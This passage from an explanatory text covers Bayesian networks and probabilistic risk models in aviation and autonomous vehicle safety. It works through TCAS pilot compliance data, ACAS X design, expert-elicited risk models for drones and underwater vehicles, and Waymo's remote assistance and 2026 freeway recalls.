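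The model has no airways or approach paths, covers only two aircraft, and has almost no drones in its data. Some recorded pilots were already following TCAS instructions, and the engineers couldn't remove the effect of those manoeuvres, although they expected the bias to be small. The laboratory has since built more models. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* lists nine networks for gliders, balloons and similar craft, learned from more than 96,000 tracks, along with networks for oceanic flights and helicopter ambulances. The model of small commercial drones generates flights from maps of the infrastructure that drones inspect, rather than from a Bayesian network.

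### What pilots did after 80,955 orders

In most earlier simulations, pilots either always obeyed TCAS advisories or obeyed them with the same probability in every encounter. Londner and Moss tested whether compliance depends on the situation. They used recordings from radars, mostly near large airports, that store each resolution advisory along with the tracks of both aircraft. They kept only encounters between two aircraft in which the first advisory was to climb or descend and TCAS did not later reverse it. This left 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016.

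A pilot counted as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the ordered direction within 15 seconds. That is well below the 1,500 feet per minute that TCAS commands, but the radar updates only every 4.6 seconds and can't measure the response more finely. By this definition, pilots complied in 56 percent of the encounters.

Experts chose the 14 nodes, which include aircraft type, airspace, the distance between the aircraft, compliance, and how far apart the aircraft finally passed. Algorithms then searched for arrows between them. The engineers sorted the nodes into four layers by time (the situation, the order, the response and the outcome) and ruled out arrows pointing back to an earlier layer. Without this rule, an algorithm could make the final distance a cause of the pilot's decision.

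The chosen graph had the second-best Bayesian score of five candidates. The best one scored only slightly higher and allowed up to eight parents per node instead of five, which would have made it harder to use in simulations. In the chosen graph, compliance has five parents. From most to least influential, they are whether the order reverses the aircraft's vertical motion, whether the aircraft are on parallel approaches, whether the order is to climb or descend, the horizontal distance and the vertical rate.

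Conditional independence makes this result useful. Once the five parents are known, the airspace or the type of aircraft adds nothing to the prediction, according to the graph. A lookup table with 336 rows, one for each combination of the parents' states, therefore replaces the whole network in a simulation. These are six of its most common rows:

| Order | Reverses the aircraft's motion | Parallel approach | Distance (nautical miles) | Vertical rate (feet per minute) | Complied | Share of encounters |
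|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Yes | Yes | Under 1 | 500–1,000 | 4% | 9.0% |
| Descend | No | Yes | Under 1 | 500–1,000 | 99.98% | 5.0% |
| Descend | No | Yes | Under 1 | Under 500 | 74% | 3.9% |
| Climb | No | No | Under 1 | Under 500 | 39% | 4.6% |
| Climb | No | No | 1–2 | Under 500 | 57% | 11.4% |
| Climb | No | No | 2–3 | Under 500 | 70% | 7.1% |

Only 4 percent of pilots obey an order to climb when they are descending to land beside another aircraft. This is understandable, since they would have to abandon the landing and the other aircraft is often in plain view. Pilots also comply less often when the other aircraft is near, perhaps because they are more likely to see it.

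In the row with almost 100 percent compliance, the aircraft were already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, so they met the 400-foot threshold without any action by the pilot. The row therefore includes both pilots who obeyed the order and any who ignored it and carried on landing. Londner and Moss suspect that their definition of compliance also explains the weak link between vertical rate and compliance. Compliance in the other encounters is about 54 percent.

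Outside parallel approaches, pilots complied with 58 percent of climb orders and 69 percent of descend orders. The Air Current reports similar FAA figures of 65 and 70 percent, and says compliance drops significantly closer to the ground.

The network's predictions had a root mean squared error of 0.39, while predicting 56 percent every time gives about 0.50. Even perfect probabilities would leave some error, because each pilot either complies or doesn't. Londner and Moss measured both errors on the encounters they had used to build the network, which favours the network. The advantage is probably small because rows had about 240 encounters on average, but some rows had none and received a default of 50 percent.

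The arrows are less certain than the predictions. Two of the five candidates, built with a different search algorithm, had no arrows to compliance from parallel approaches or the direction of the order, yet their error was only slightly higher, at 0.40. The radar also doesn't record whether the pilot saw the other aircraft or what the controller said, and both probably affect compliance strongly. The arrow from distance to compliance may therefore partly reflect whether the pilot saw the other aircraft.

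### Why an average pilot makes TCAS look safer

Londner and Moss then put the lookup table into a simulation of 3,976,080 encounters drawn from the Lincoln encounter model. They needed simulated encounters because few of the recorded ones would have ended in a near mid-air collision without TCAS. The simulated set contained many such cases, each with a low weight because they are rare in real traffic.

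The measure of safety was the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. A lower ratio is better, and 1 means TCAS makes no difference. The table applied only when the first order that changed an aircraft's vertical rate was a climb or a descent. These encounters accounted for about 20 percent of the total by weight, but 88 percent of the risk.

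For these encounters, the table gave an average compliance of 66 percent. The engineers compared it with a model in which every pilot complied with probability 0.66 whatever the situation. Although average compliance was the same in both models, the risk ratio was 21 percent higher with the table when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11 percent higher when the other aircraft had only a transponder.

The reason is that the average hides which orders pilots ignore. If N is the probability of a near collision without TCAS, c the probability that the pilot complies and b the reduction in risk from complying, then

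remaining risk = average of N − average of (c × b)

Replacing every c with its average gives the right answer only if compliance is unrelated to the benefit. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of encounter. In the dangerous kind, complying lowers the probability of a near collision from 0.5 to 0.1, and half the pilots comply. In the mild kind it lowers the probability from 0.05 to 0.01, and 82 percent comply. The average compliance is 66 percent, but it matters how it is divided:

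| | Remaining risk, dangerous kind | Remaining risk, mild kind | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pilot complies with probability 0.66 | 0.236 | 0.024 | 0.47 |
| Compliance depends on the encounter | 0.300 | 0.017 | 0.58 |

The fixed compliance rate understates the risk because it includes TCAS rescues in dangerous encounters where many pilots would have ignored the order. If pilots complied more often in the most dangerous encounters, a fixed rate would instead overstate the risk.

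This argument holds for any warning system, but the figure of 21 percent is less certain. In the simulation, compliance fell sharply in the encounters where it would have helped most, which were typically head-on and level. The table's low compliance rates for those encounters came from real data that included parallel departures and other routine procedures, where the pilots could probably see each other. Real pilots on a collision course might comply more often than the table predicts. On the other hand, the simulation may have overstated how well complying pilots responded. It gave them all the standard five-second reaction and full acceleration, although a recorded pilot needed to reach only 400 feet per minute to count as complying.

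A wrong pilot model can also lead engineers to choose the wrong advice. If a climb would be slightly safer with a perfectly obedient pilot, but real pilots are more likely to obey an order to descend, the system should order the descent.

### Working out the advice before take-off

The successor to TCAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), accounts for pilots' behaviour when it chooses its orders. The FAA has been developing it since 2008, according to FlightGlobal. The version for large aircraft is ACAS Xa. Pilots see much the same display and hear much the same orders as with TCAS, but optimised tables replace most of the fixed rules that TCAS uses to choose them.

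Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe an early research version in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011). Its simulated pilot had a one-in-six chance of starting to respond in each second after a first order, for an average delay of five seconds. Both aircraft also accelerated at random. The penalties were 1 for a near mid-air collision, 0.01 for issuing an order, 0.009 for strengthening one and 0.01 for reversing one. An order was therefore worth issuing, roughly, if it lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point.

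Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest horizontally. At that moment, the cost is 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. For one second earlier, the computer calculates the cost of every possible order in every possible state, on the assumption that the best order will follow. It repeats this for each earlier second:

cost with k seconds left (state, order) = immediate cost + sum over next states of P(next state | state, order) × lowest cost with k − 1 seconds left

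Each state combines the relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical rates, the current order and whether the pilot is obeying it. There were between 472,000 and 1.75 million states, depending on the pilot model. A separate table holds the probability that the aircraft will be in horizontal conflict after one second, two seconds and so on. In flight, the software weights the costs by these probabilities and picks the order with the lowest result. This mostly involves looking up numbers, because the heavy computation was done on the ground, where it took minutes.

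The software can't directly observe whether the pilot is obeying, so it updates a probability by Bayes' rule each time it measures the aircraft's vertical rate. In one simulated encounter, ordering a descent had an expected cost of 0.044, compared with 0.046 for no order and 0.055 for a climb, so the system ordered a descent. Two seconds later it ordered a steeper one. Ten seconds after the pilot began to respond, the system estimated a 0.95 probability that the pilot was obeying. The aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. When TCAS handled the same encounter, it gave its first order six seconds later than this system had, and a near mid-air collision followed.

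The researchers ran half a million simulated encounters with three kinds of pilot. The table gives near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters:

| Pilots in the simulation | TCAS | New system, designed for punctual pilots | New system, designed for variable pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always respond on time | 11.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Respond at random, may ignore a changed order | 26.9 | 14.0 | 7.2 |
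| Respond at random, may keep following the old order | 20.6 | 9.3 | 6.5 |

A system designed for punctual pilots did well with them but had 2.4 times as many near collisions when many simulated pilots ignored changed orders. Designing for variable pilots barely reduced performance when the pilots were punctual. The new system issued orders in about 13 percent of the encounters, compared with 47.5 percent for TCAS. However, the simulated pilots followed the same simple kind of model that the designers used in the optimisation, and the simulation had no sensor errors.

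The operational version accounts for sensor errors, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014), the FAA contractor Michael Castle describes the cycle. Every second, the software reduces the situation to five state variables and looks up the cost of each possible order in the table. In one example, not alerting the crew cost 0.8 and levelling off cost 0.1, so the system ordered the crew to level off. It calculates a few costs in flight, such as those that stop it from ordering a descent near the ground. Castle reported that early versions had 40 to 60 percent as many near collisions as TCAS in simulation and issued 30 to 40 percent fewer orders.

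### Where the Bayesian networks are

Several parts of this work use probability, but only some use a Bayesian network:

| Task | Method | Bayesian network? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating test encounters | Networks learned from radar tracks | Yes |
| Predicting compliance in Londner and Moss's tests | Learned network, reduced to a lookup table | Yes |
| Modelling the pilot in the 2011 design | Markov chain with probabilities set by hand | No |
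| Computing the costs before flight | Dynamic programming | No |
| Tracking the pilot's response in flight | Bayes' rule | No |
| Choosing the order in flight | Lookup tables and some extra rules | No |

The Markov chain is mathematically equivalent to a small dynamic Bayesian network, but neither its arrows nor its tables were learned from radar data. In 2009 Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested using the encounter models to predict how the other aircraft would manoeuvre, but the 2011 design used random accelerations instead.

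The networks still influence the advice indirectly. Stroeve describes how the designers of ACAS X simulate many encounters, count the near collisions and unnecessary orders, adjust the costs, and simulate again. If an encounter network made some dangerous situation too rare, the designers would have less reason to adjust the costs for it. This concern is clearest for ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, because its developers didn't have enough radar observations of drones and used encounter models of crewed aircraft instead.

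### Approved, but not compulsory

Since March 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* has required large turbine-powered aeroplanes in Europe to carry either the current TCAS or ACAS Xa. The rule covers those that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes or may carry more than 19 passengers. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, ACAS Xa is the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS in European airspace. Operators don't have to switch, but FlightGlobal reports that closer spacing between aircraft would depend on ACAS Xa, because TCAS would then give too many unnecessary orders.

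According to Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, the FAA has also approved the system. Approval allows airlines to install it, but doesn't show how many have done so or how their pilots respond to it.

The collision of an airliner and a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River near Washington in January 2025 increased the pressure to go further. FlightGlobal reports that FAA engineers later replayed the collision in simulation with a prototype of ACAS Xr, the helicopter version. The helicopter's crew would have received a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact. That is long enough to act, but how the crew would have responded is unknown.

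The aviation news outlet AIN (2026) reported in June that the two houses of the US Congress were negotiating over rival bills. Operators would have to install at least equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, and possibly ACAS X. ACAS Xr was not yet ready for a mandate. In March, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) had invited comments on a draft of the ACAS Xr technical standard.

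### Doubts about the tests

Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that the tests behind ACAS X vary the encounters thoroughly but vary sensors and pilots too little. Evaluators usually simulate each encounter once with perfect altimeters, then add a random altimeter error to the final vertical distance. This method ignores the effect of the error on the system's advice, though a small error can lead the system to order a climb instead of a descent.

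In one of Stroeve's simulated encounters, two aircraft with ACAS Xa were both descending, and only one pilot followed the system's orders. Without sensor errors, the system reversed its first order and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart vertically. With small sensor errors, some runs ended the same way, but in another the system ordered the pilot to descend faster, and a near mid-air collision followed. Simulating the encounter without sensor errors and then adding an error to the 1,376 feet would not have revealed this outcome.

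Stroeve compared the two ways of including altimeter errors on sets of 50,000 encounters each. For encounters with horizontal turns, including the errors during the flight raised the estimated probability of a near collision by 63 percent for ACAS Xa and 5.6 percent for TCAS. For encounters with changes in vertical rate, the increases were 20 percent for ACAS Xa and 8 percent for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa to the simplified tests.

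These increases start from different levels of risk, and the level for ACAS Xa was much lower in encounters with turns. All the encounters were on course for a near collision, and Stroeve didn't weight them by how often they happen. The figures therefore show a weakness in the usual test method, but not that ACAS Xa is more dangerous than TCAS in real traffic.

Pilots' behaviour usually mattered more than sensor errors or the choice between the two systems. In another encounter with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart vertically when one pilot ignored the orders, but came within near-collision range when that pilot obeyed slowly. The late manoeuvre conflicted with a new order to the other aircraft. A yes-or-no node for compliance, like the one in Londner and Moss's network, can't represent this case without another node for the delay.

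van Beek (2021), in *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, a master's thesis, also found that ACAS Xa generally had fewer near collisions but was more sensitive to pilots' responses and altimeter errors. Doubling one of the most influential errors or delays roughly doubled its probability of a near collision. This isn't independent confirmation, since Stroeve co-supervised the thesis and van Beek used the same simulator.

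Outsiders can't easily check whether the designers of ACAS Xa tuned it too closely to their own tests. The published standard defines 362 algorithms over 489 pages, but leaves out the decision model and the costs used to produce the lookup tables. The tables take up 80 megabytes and contain only the results of the optimisation. An evaluator can look up how often aircraft in the Lincoln encounter model turn while climbing, but not why ACAS Xa prefers a descent. Stroeve therefore recommends that certification tests use different pilot and sensor models from those used in the design, as evaluators already do with encounter models.

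## Risk models built from expert judgement and accident reports

Londner and Moss could count how pilots responded to collision warnings because radar had recorded 80,955 of them. Nobody has a comparable record of drone crashes or of misunderstandings between an operator and an underwater vehicle. Engineers building a network for such cases take its structure from published research and accident reports, and most of its probabilities from experts. The result is usually a risk model, which estimates how likely a journey is to go wrong and which causes matter most.

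### Building a network without much data

Building a risk model starts with a list of causes. Some engineers convert an existing fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of component failures, into a Bayesian network. *UAS Risk Analysis using Bayesian Belief Networks*, a 2016 Virginia Tech thesis, shows that a fault tree is a special case of a Bayesian network. In a simple fault tree for a drone, a motor failure always leads to a crash. A Bayesian network can keep the same diagram but give a crash a probability of, say, 0.3 after a motor failure if the drone has six motors and can usually land on five.

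Each node then needs states that different people would assign in the same way. *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, a 2017 paper by Thieme and Utne of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines an operator's experience as low if it is under half a year and high if it is over one year. The paper rates a vehicle's false alarms as high if more than one status message in 1,000 is wrong.

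Eliciting the probabilities is the most laborious step. One node in their network, the operator's performance, has eight parents with three states each, so its table has 6,561 rows. Instead of estimating each row, Thieme and Utne rated each parent's influence as weak or strong, and used a ready-made set of probabilities for each rating:

| State of the parent | Child worst / middle / best, weak influence | Child worst / middle / best, strong influence |
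|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 |
| Best | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.01 / 0.09 / 0.90 |

Each row of the child's table is a weighted average of these sets, in which a strong parent counts three times as much as a weak one. For example, the performance of the vehicle's autonomous functions has two strong parents, their reliability and the vehicle's awareness of its situation. If reliability is in the middle state and awareness in the worst, the probability of low performance is

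0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.475

Eight ratings fill all 6,561 rows, but averaging lets one good quality make up for a bad one. If the functions are unreliable and awareness is excellent, the table assigns probabilities of 0.455 to high performance, 0.09 to medium and 0.455 to low. A vehicle that understands its surroundings but often fails to do what it should would probably perform well less often than that.

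Once the network is complete, the engineers run a sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time and records how much the result changes. They can vary the probabilities in the tables over a plausible range, as Díaz de León Torres and colleagues describe, to find out which estimates deserve more work. In the braking example, lowering the probability of poor grip in rain from 0.4 to below 0.35 changed the recommended action, so that number would be worth measuring. They can also set each node to its worst and best states to find out which real-world factor is most worth improving.

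### An underwater vehicle and its operators

Radio signals hardly travel through seawater, so operators can't steer an autonomous underwater vehicle directly. They plan the mission, monitor it through slow acoustic messages and abort it if necessary. Thieme and Utne used a network of 24 nodes to study what makes this collaboration between operators and vehicle work. Fifteen of the nodes are inputs, such as training, shift pattern, interface design and message delay. The final node gives the probability that the collaboration is adequate.

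Thieme and Utne took the nodes and arrows from earlier research. Some factors influence each other. For instance, a high workload makes operators rely too much on the vehicle, while distrust makes them check it more often, which adds to their workload. A Bayesian network can't contain both arrows, so they kept the direction that appeared more often in the literature.

For a REMUS 100, a small vehicle that the university uses to survey Norwegian fjords, the network gave a 71.4 percent probability that the collaboration was adequate. This rose to 95.1 percent with every adjustable input in its best state and fell to 23.4 percent with every one in its worst.

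The vehicle's reliability and awareness had the most influence. Setting either to its worst state reduced the probability by more than a quarter. Among the human factors, training and experience mattered most. Communication between operators, mission length and false alarms hardly changed the result.

Much of this ranking follows from one assumption. Thieme and Utne placed the vehicle at level 7 on a ten-level scale of autonomy, without a source, and at that level their formula gives the vehicle's performance a weight of 0.65 and the operators' performance 0.35. At level 4, where people and vehicle share control, the weights are the other way round. The rest of the network stays the same, so their published tables and results are enough to work out how the ranking would change:

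| Input raised to its best state | Gain at level 7 (percentage points) | Gain at level 4 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of autonomous functions | 7.1 | about 3.6 |
| Vehicle's awareness | 4.4 | about 2.4 |
| Operators' training | 5.8 | about 10.8 |
| Operators' experience | 5.3 | about 9.8 |

The network does not establish which level is right, but the choice affects spending. A laboratory manager who accepted level 7 would spend money on the vehicle's software first, while one who preferred level 4 would hire or train people.

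The numbers for training and experience also come from a single set of ratings, because the method the operators had used treats the two as one factor, so the same judgement enters the network twice. That judgement was harsh and was made when the laboratory had completed only 12 missions. Thieme and Utne warn that more recent data might give a better result.

### Crash reports as a source of probabilities

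Accident reports seem more objective than ratings. Allouch, Koubâa and colleagues (2019) used them in *Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Analysis and Safety Assessment of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* to model a delivery drone that flies over a city while a user controls it over the internet. They first listed the hazards according to two international standards for machine safety and graded each in words. Permanent loss of the satellite signal, for example, was "remote" in likelihood but "catastrophic" in severity, which made it a "serious" risk. For the network, they grouped the causes into external ones, such as weather and attacks on the software, and internal ones, such as a dead battery or a failed autopilot.

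Their eight sources disagree widely about the causes of accidents, with the share due to pilot error ranging from 11 to 65 percent. One covers fatal accidents since 1960, long before civilian drones existed, so most of the pilots in it must have been on board.

Better accident reports would still show only how often a cause is present when a drone crashes, whereas the network needs the probability that it is present on any flight. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 flights, loses power on five of them, and has 10 crashes, four of them after a loss of power. Loss of power then precedes 40 percent of crashes but happens on only 0.05 percent of flights, so using 40 percent as the prior would overstate its probability by a factor of 800. Allouch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no figures for how often drones are exposed to each cause. They call their inputs frequencies rather than probabilities,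 and describe them as illustrative.

The output is therefore a distribution over five classes of crash risk, from negligible to very high, rather than the probability that a drone will crash. The probability of the "very high" class started at 18 percent and rose to 23 percent after a pilot error, to 34 percent with four external hazards present, and to 48 percent with two internal hazards.

Allouch and colleagues then ran a sensitivity analysis and drew the results as a tornado graph, a bar chart with the longest bar on top. Changing external causes from remote to frequent raised the probability of the "very high" class from 0.102 to 0.531. The same change in internal causes raised it from 0.075 to 0.502. They conclude that external causes contribute by far the most, but the bars are 0.429 and 0.427 long, a difference too small to rank them when the inputs are this uncertain.

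### Dividing the blame

A network can also estimate who is responsible when several parts fail together. Gopalswamy and Rathinam (2018), in *Infrastructure Enabled Autonomy*, propose that carmakers supply only a car that software can steer, accelerate and brake. Road operators would provide sensors along the road, and a third company would supply the device in the car that makes the decisions. Gopalswamy and Rathinam argue that carmakers would then face roughly the liability they have today, instead of becoming liable for everything a human driver used to do.

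Their network has a yes-or-no fault node for each of the three components, an outcome node for the severity of the accident, and a blame node for each component. All the faulty components share the blame equally. In their example, the probability of a fault is 0.05 for the car, 0.1 for the road sensors and 0.3 for the decision software, and the severity depends on how many components are faulty. For an accident with two faults, the software supplier's share is proportional to its own fault rate times the probability that exactly one of the others is faulty too:

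0.3 × (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.042

The corresponding figures are 0.017 for the carmaker and 0.032 for the road operator. They give the middle row of this table, and the same rule gives the other two rows.

| Faulty components | Carmaker | Road operator | Software supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 19% | 72% |
| Two | 19% | 35% | 46% |
| Three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Dividing blame equally gives the least reliable company a smaller share as accidents become more severe, and the carmaker would probably object to this.

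The network also assumes that faults are independent, although the software acts on data from the road sensors. If the sensors miss a stalled car and the software drives into it, somebody has to decide whether relying on the sensors was a software fault. An arrow from the sensor fault to the software fault would represent this dependence, but the equal split would still need justification.

Expected shares like these could help companies agree on a contract or an insurance premium, but after a crash, investigators would have evidence about that particular crash. If the logs showed that the road sensors had worked, the carmaker and the software supplier would each bear half the blame for a two-fault accident, whatever their usual fault rates. Gopalswamy and Rathinam ask whether companies could split liability this way in practice.

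### Checking a model when accidents are rare

Experts tend to be overconfident in their estimates. When people give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true value, they usually make it too narrow. The underwater network has a small example of overconfidence. Several of its inputs come from two operators' ratings of six possible mishaps, so each of these inputs is based on only 12 ratings. No rating put communication in the worst state, and Thieme and Utne entered 0.001 for that state to allow for some uncertainty. But even if the 12 ratings were independent, they would be compatible with a true share as high as 22 percent. The error matters little here because communication barely affects the result, but a similar error in an influential input could change the advice.

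Real missions could expose such errors, but there are seldom enough of them. If poor collaboration doubled the chance of an aborted mission from 10 to 20 percent, detecting that reliably would take about 200 missions with good collaboration and 200 with poor. The university had analysed the logs of nine missions. One had ended early because of a failed thruster, and nobody had documented the circumstances.

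Thieme and Utne state that they lacked the data to test their network's predictions, so they validated it mainly by comparing it with six earlier publications. They assumed that the structure was sound because they had built it from the literature and it resembled an older model of how people use automation. They were also encouraged that reliability, training and experience came out as influential, as other researchers had found. Such a comparison can reveal a forgotten factor but not a mistake that the literature shares, and agreement is to be expected when the same literature guided the choice of arrows and weights.

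*Safety of Flight Prediction for Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a 2018 thesis also from Virginia Tech, compares a network with hand-set numbers, the same kind of network with numbers learned from data, and a dynamic network that also learns from data. The dynamic network best predicted whether a small drone would fly safely, given its condition and the weather. This is some evidence against relying on hand-set numbers alone, though the dynamic network also had the advantage of following changes over time.

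The best reply to these doubts is that a network's assumptions are explicit, so anyone can challenge and change them. Because Thieme and Utne published their weights, it took only a few multiplications to work out the effect of moving the underwater vehicle from level 7 to level 4. If a safety committee had simply declared the mission "medium risk", a critic could have disagreed but couldn't have calculated how a different assumption would change the result.

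This is an advantage only if somebody does the checking. Allouch and colleagues give the probability of a "very high" risk as 17.961 percent. That is more precise than sources ranging from 11 to 65 percent can support, and the five digits may make readers less inclined to question the figure. It would be more honest to report the range of results that the plausible inputs produce.

### The conditions a vehicle is designed for

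Safety engineers now also use Bayesian networks to describe a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work. Wiesbrock argues that a test of a neural detector means little unless its cases occur in the same proportions as in real use. In his example, a classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 percent on a test of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and 86 percent on a test of 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the true figure is 90.7 percent, which either tester could calculate by reweighting the results.

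For vehicles the proportions are harder to work out because conditions occur together. Suppose that the sun is low during 5 percent of driving time and the road is wet during 20 percent. If the two were independent, a car would meet glare from a wet road 1 percent of the time. But suppose that winter accounts for a quarter of the driving, with low sun 14 percent of the time and wet roads 50 percent, against 2 and 10 percent in the rest of the year. The overall rates are the same, yet the combination now occurs

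0.25 × 0.14 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 1.9 percent

of the time. A test set that ignored the season would contain about half as many of these scenes as it should. Wiesbrock's networks represent such dependencies, and a program can draw representative test cases from them or reweight old results. The numbers behind them may still be estimates, but weather and traffic records can correct them far more easily than the handful of accidents can correct a crash model.

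Glare is also a typical concern of ISO 21448, the international standard for road vehicle hazards that occur when nothing has broken. A camera dazzled by low sun is working as designed. The standard defines circumstances that expose such a weakness as triggering conditions, and engineers who follow it look for these conditions, assess the risk and reduce it. The standard doesn't require Bayesian networks, but they suit the task. Adee and colleagues use them for lidar, and their search for scenes that the network explains badly addresses the harder part of the standard, finding hazardous conditions that nobody has thought of yet.

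To decide whether to permit a flight, many drone regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. *A Bayesian Network Augmentation of JARUS SORA 2.5* (2026) keeps the method's fixed decision rules and adds a Bayesian network only where the operation is uncertain, as with the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. This is sensible because applicants can still see which rule applies to them. The combined method is so far a proof of concept.

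### Estimates that change during the journey

People use most of these models before a vehicle sets off. The models help a laboratory plan a mission, a manufacturer choose safeguards or a regulator judge an application, and an expert has days to question a strange result. A network that runs while the vehicle is moving needs current data, and its output may lead to an action within seconds.

*The Risk Assessment for Unmanned Vehicle Using Bayesian Network* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents a network of this second kind for the simulated car that lost its satellite signal for 40 seconds. Observations feed four yes-or-no nodes, for navigation, protection against attacks, the state of the devices and the control system. These nodes determine whether the car still meets its safety requirement. Two more nodes represent whether the monitoring unit works and whether its alarm arrives in time,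 because a late alarm is of little use.

The car also had inertial navigation, which calculates its position from its own acceleration and rotation, so losing the satellites wasn't immediately dangerous. But if the accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared and nothing else corrects the position, the calculated position is off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 8 metres, more than two lanes, after 40. A yes-or-no navigation node can't show this gradual drift, so the designer has to decide how large an error counts as "no". The error would reach a limit of 1 metre after 14 seconds.

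NASA's Langley Research Center has developed a fuller system for small drones. Ancel, Capristan and colleagues, in *Real-time Risk Assessment Framework for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM)*, describe three connected programs. A Bayesian network takes in live data about the drone's components and calculates the probability of mishaps such as an uncontrolled crash. A second program predicts where the drone would fall, and a third estimates how many people it would hurt:

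expected casualties per crash = people per square metre × casualty area

The casualty area is the ground where a falling drone would injure anyone present. Ancel and colleagues suggest that data from mobile phone masts could show how many people are there at the time.

Suppose a drone is flying over a district with 4,000 people per square kilometre and has a casualty area of 5 square metres. A crash would cause 0.02 casualties on average. If the probability of a crash during the rest of the flight is 1 in 10,000, the risk is 0.000002 casualties. If the battery voltage then drops and the network raises the probability to 1 in 50, the risk becomes 200 times as high. A detour over a park with 100 people per square kilometre would reduce it by a factor of 40, and would still be worthwhile if the longer route doubled the probability of a crash.

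Ancel and colleagues reject failure rates from crewed aircraft as a baseline because small drones have far fewer backup systems. They use experts' estimates where they have no failure data, and expect live readings to reduce their reliance on these estimates. A voltage reading replaces a guess about how often batteries fail. But without records of flights with weak batteries, an expert still has to estimate how often a weak battery ends in a crash, and the 1 in 50 figure depends on that estimate. The system shows the risk on a ground station's screen, and the operator or traffic controller decides whether to change the route.

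## What driverless fleets and aircraft in service show

Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, and some light aircraft can now land without a pilot, but people still make some of the high-level decisions for both.

### Remote operators

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs thousands of robotaxis in US cities. When a car is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote operator for help. The operator looks at the car's camera images and might say which lane is open at a row of cones, or propose a path. According to Waymo, the car treats the answer as one more piece of information, can reject it, and stays in control throughout.

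In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Even if every agent worked without a pause, each car could have received an average of only about 84 seconds of attention per hour. This staffing level limits how much help the cars get, but it doesn't show how many of their decisions depend on that help, because a ten-second answer can settle what a car does at a junction.

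The average also doesn't show surges in requests. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from an agent. So many did so at once that replies came late, and cars stood still in the road. The power cut had made many cars uncertain at the same time, just as rain affects both a camera and the tyres. A company that planned its staffing as if requests were independent would have too few agents during such surges.

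An influence diagram could include "ask an agent" as an action whose utility falls as the expected wait grows. The wait would have to be a node that depends on how many other cars are asking.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's staff also decide where the cars may drive, and in 2026 they twice took them off freeways because of construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the early incidents. Six times in April, a car drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software, and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

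*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and another tried to get past a police road block the next day. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

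Waymo then paused freeway trips in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars continued to run on ordinary streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, says that one concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. With earlier filings, they make a series:

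| Recall | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then moved off before it had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm | Software update |
| Spring 2026 | Slowed for a flooded lane but might not stop | Changes to operations |
| July 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update and more remote assistance |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | No freeway driving until Waymo finds a fix |
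| November 2026 | Stopped for an officer's signal but might not stay stopped | Software update, finished on 6 November |

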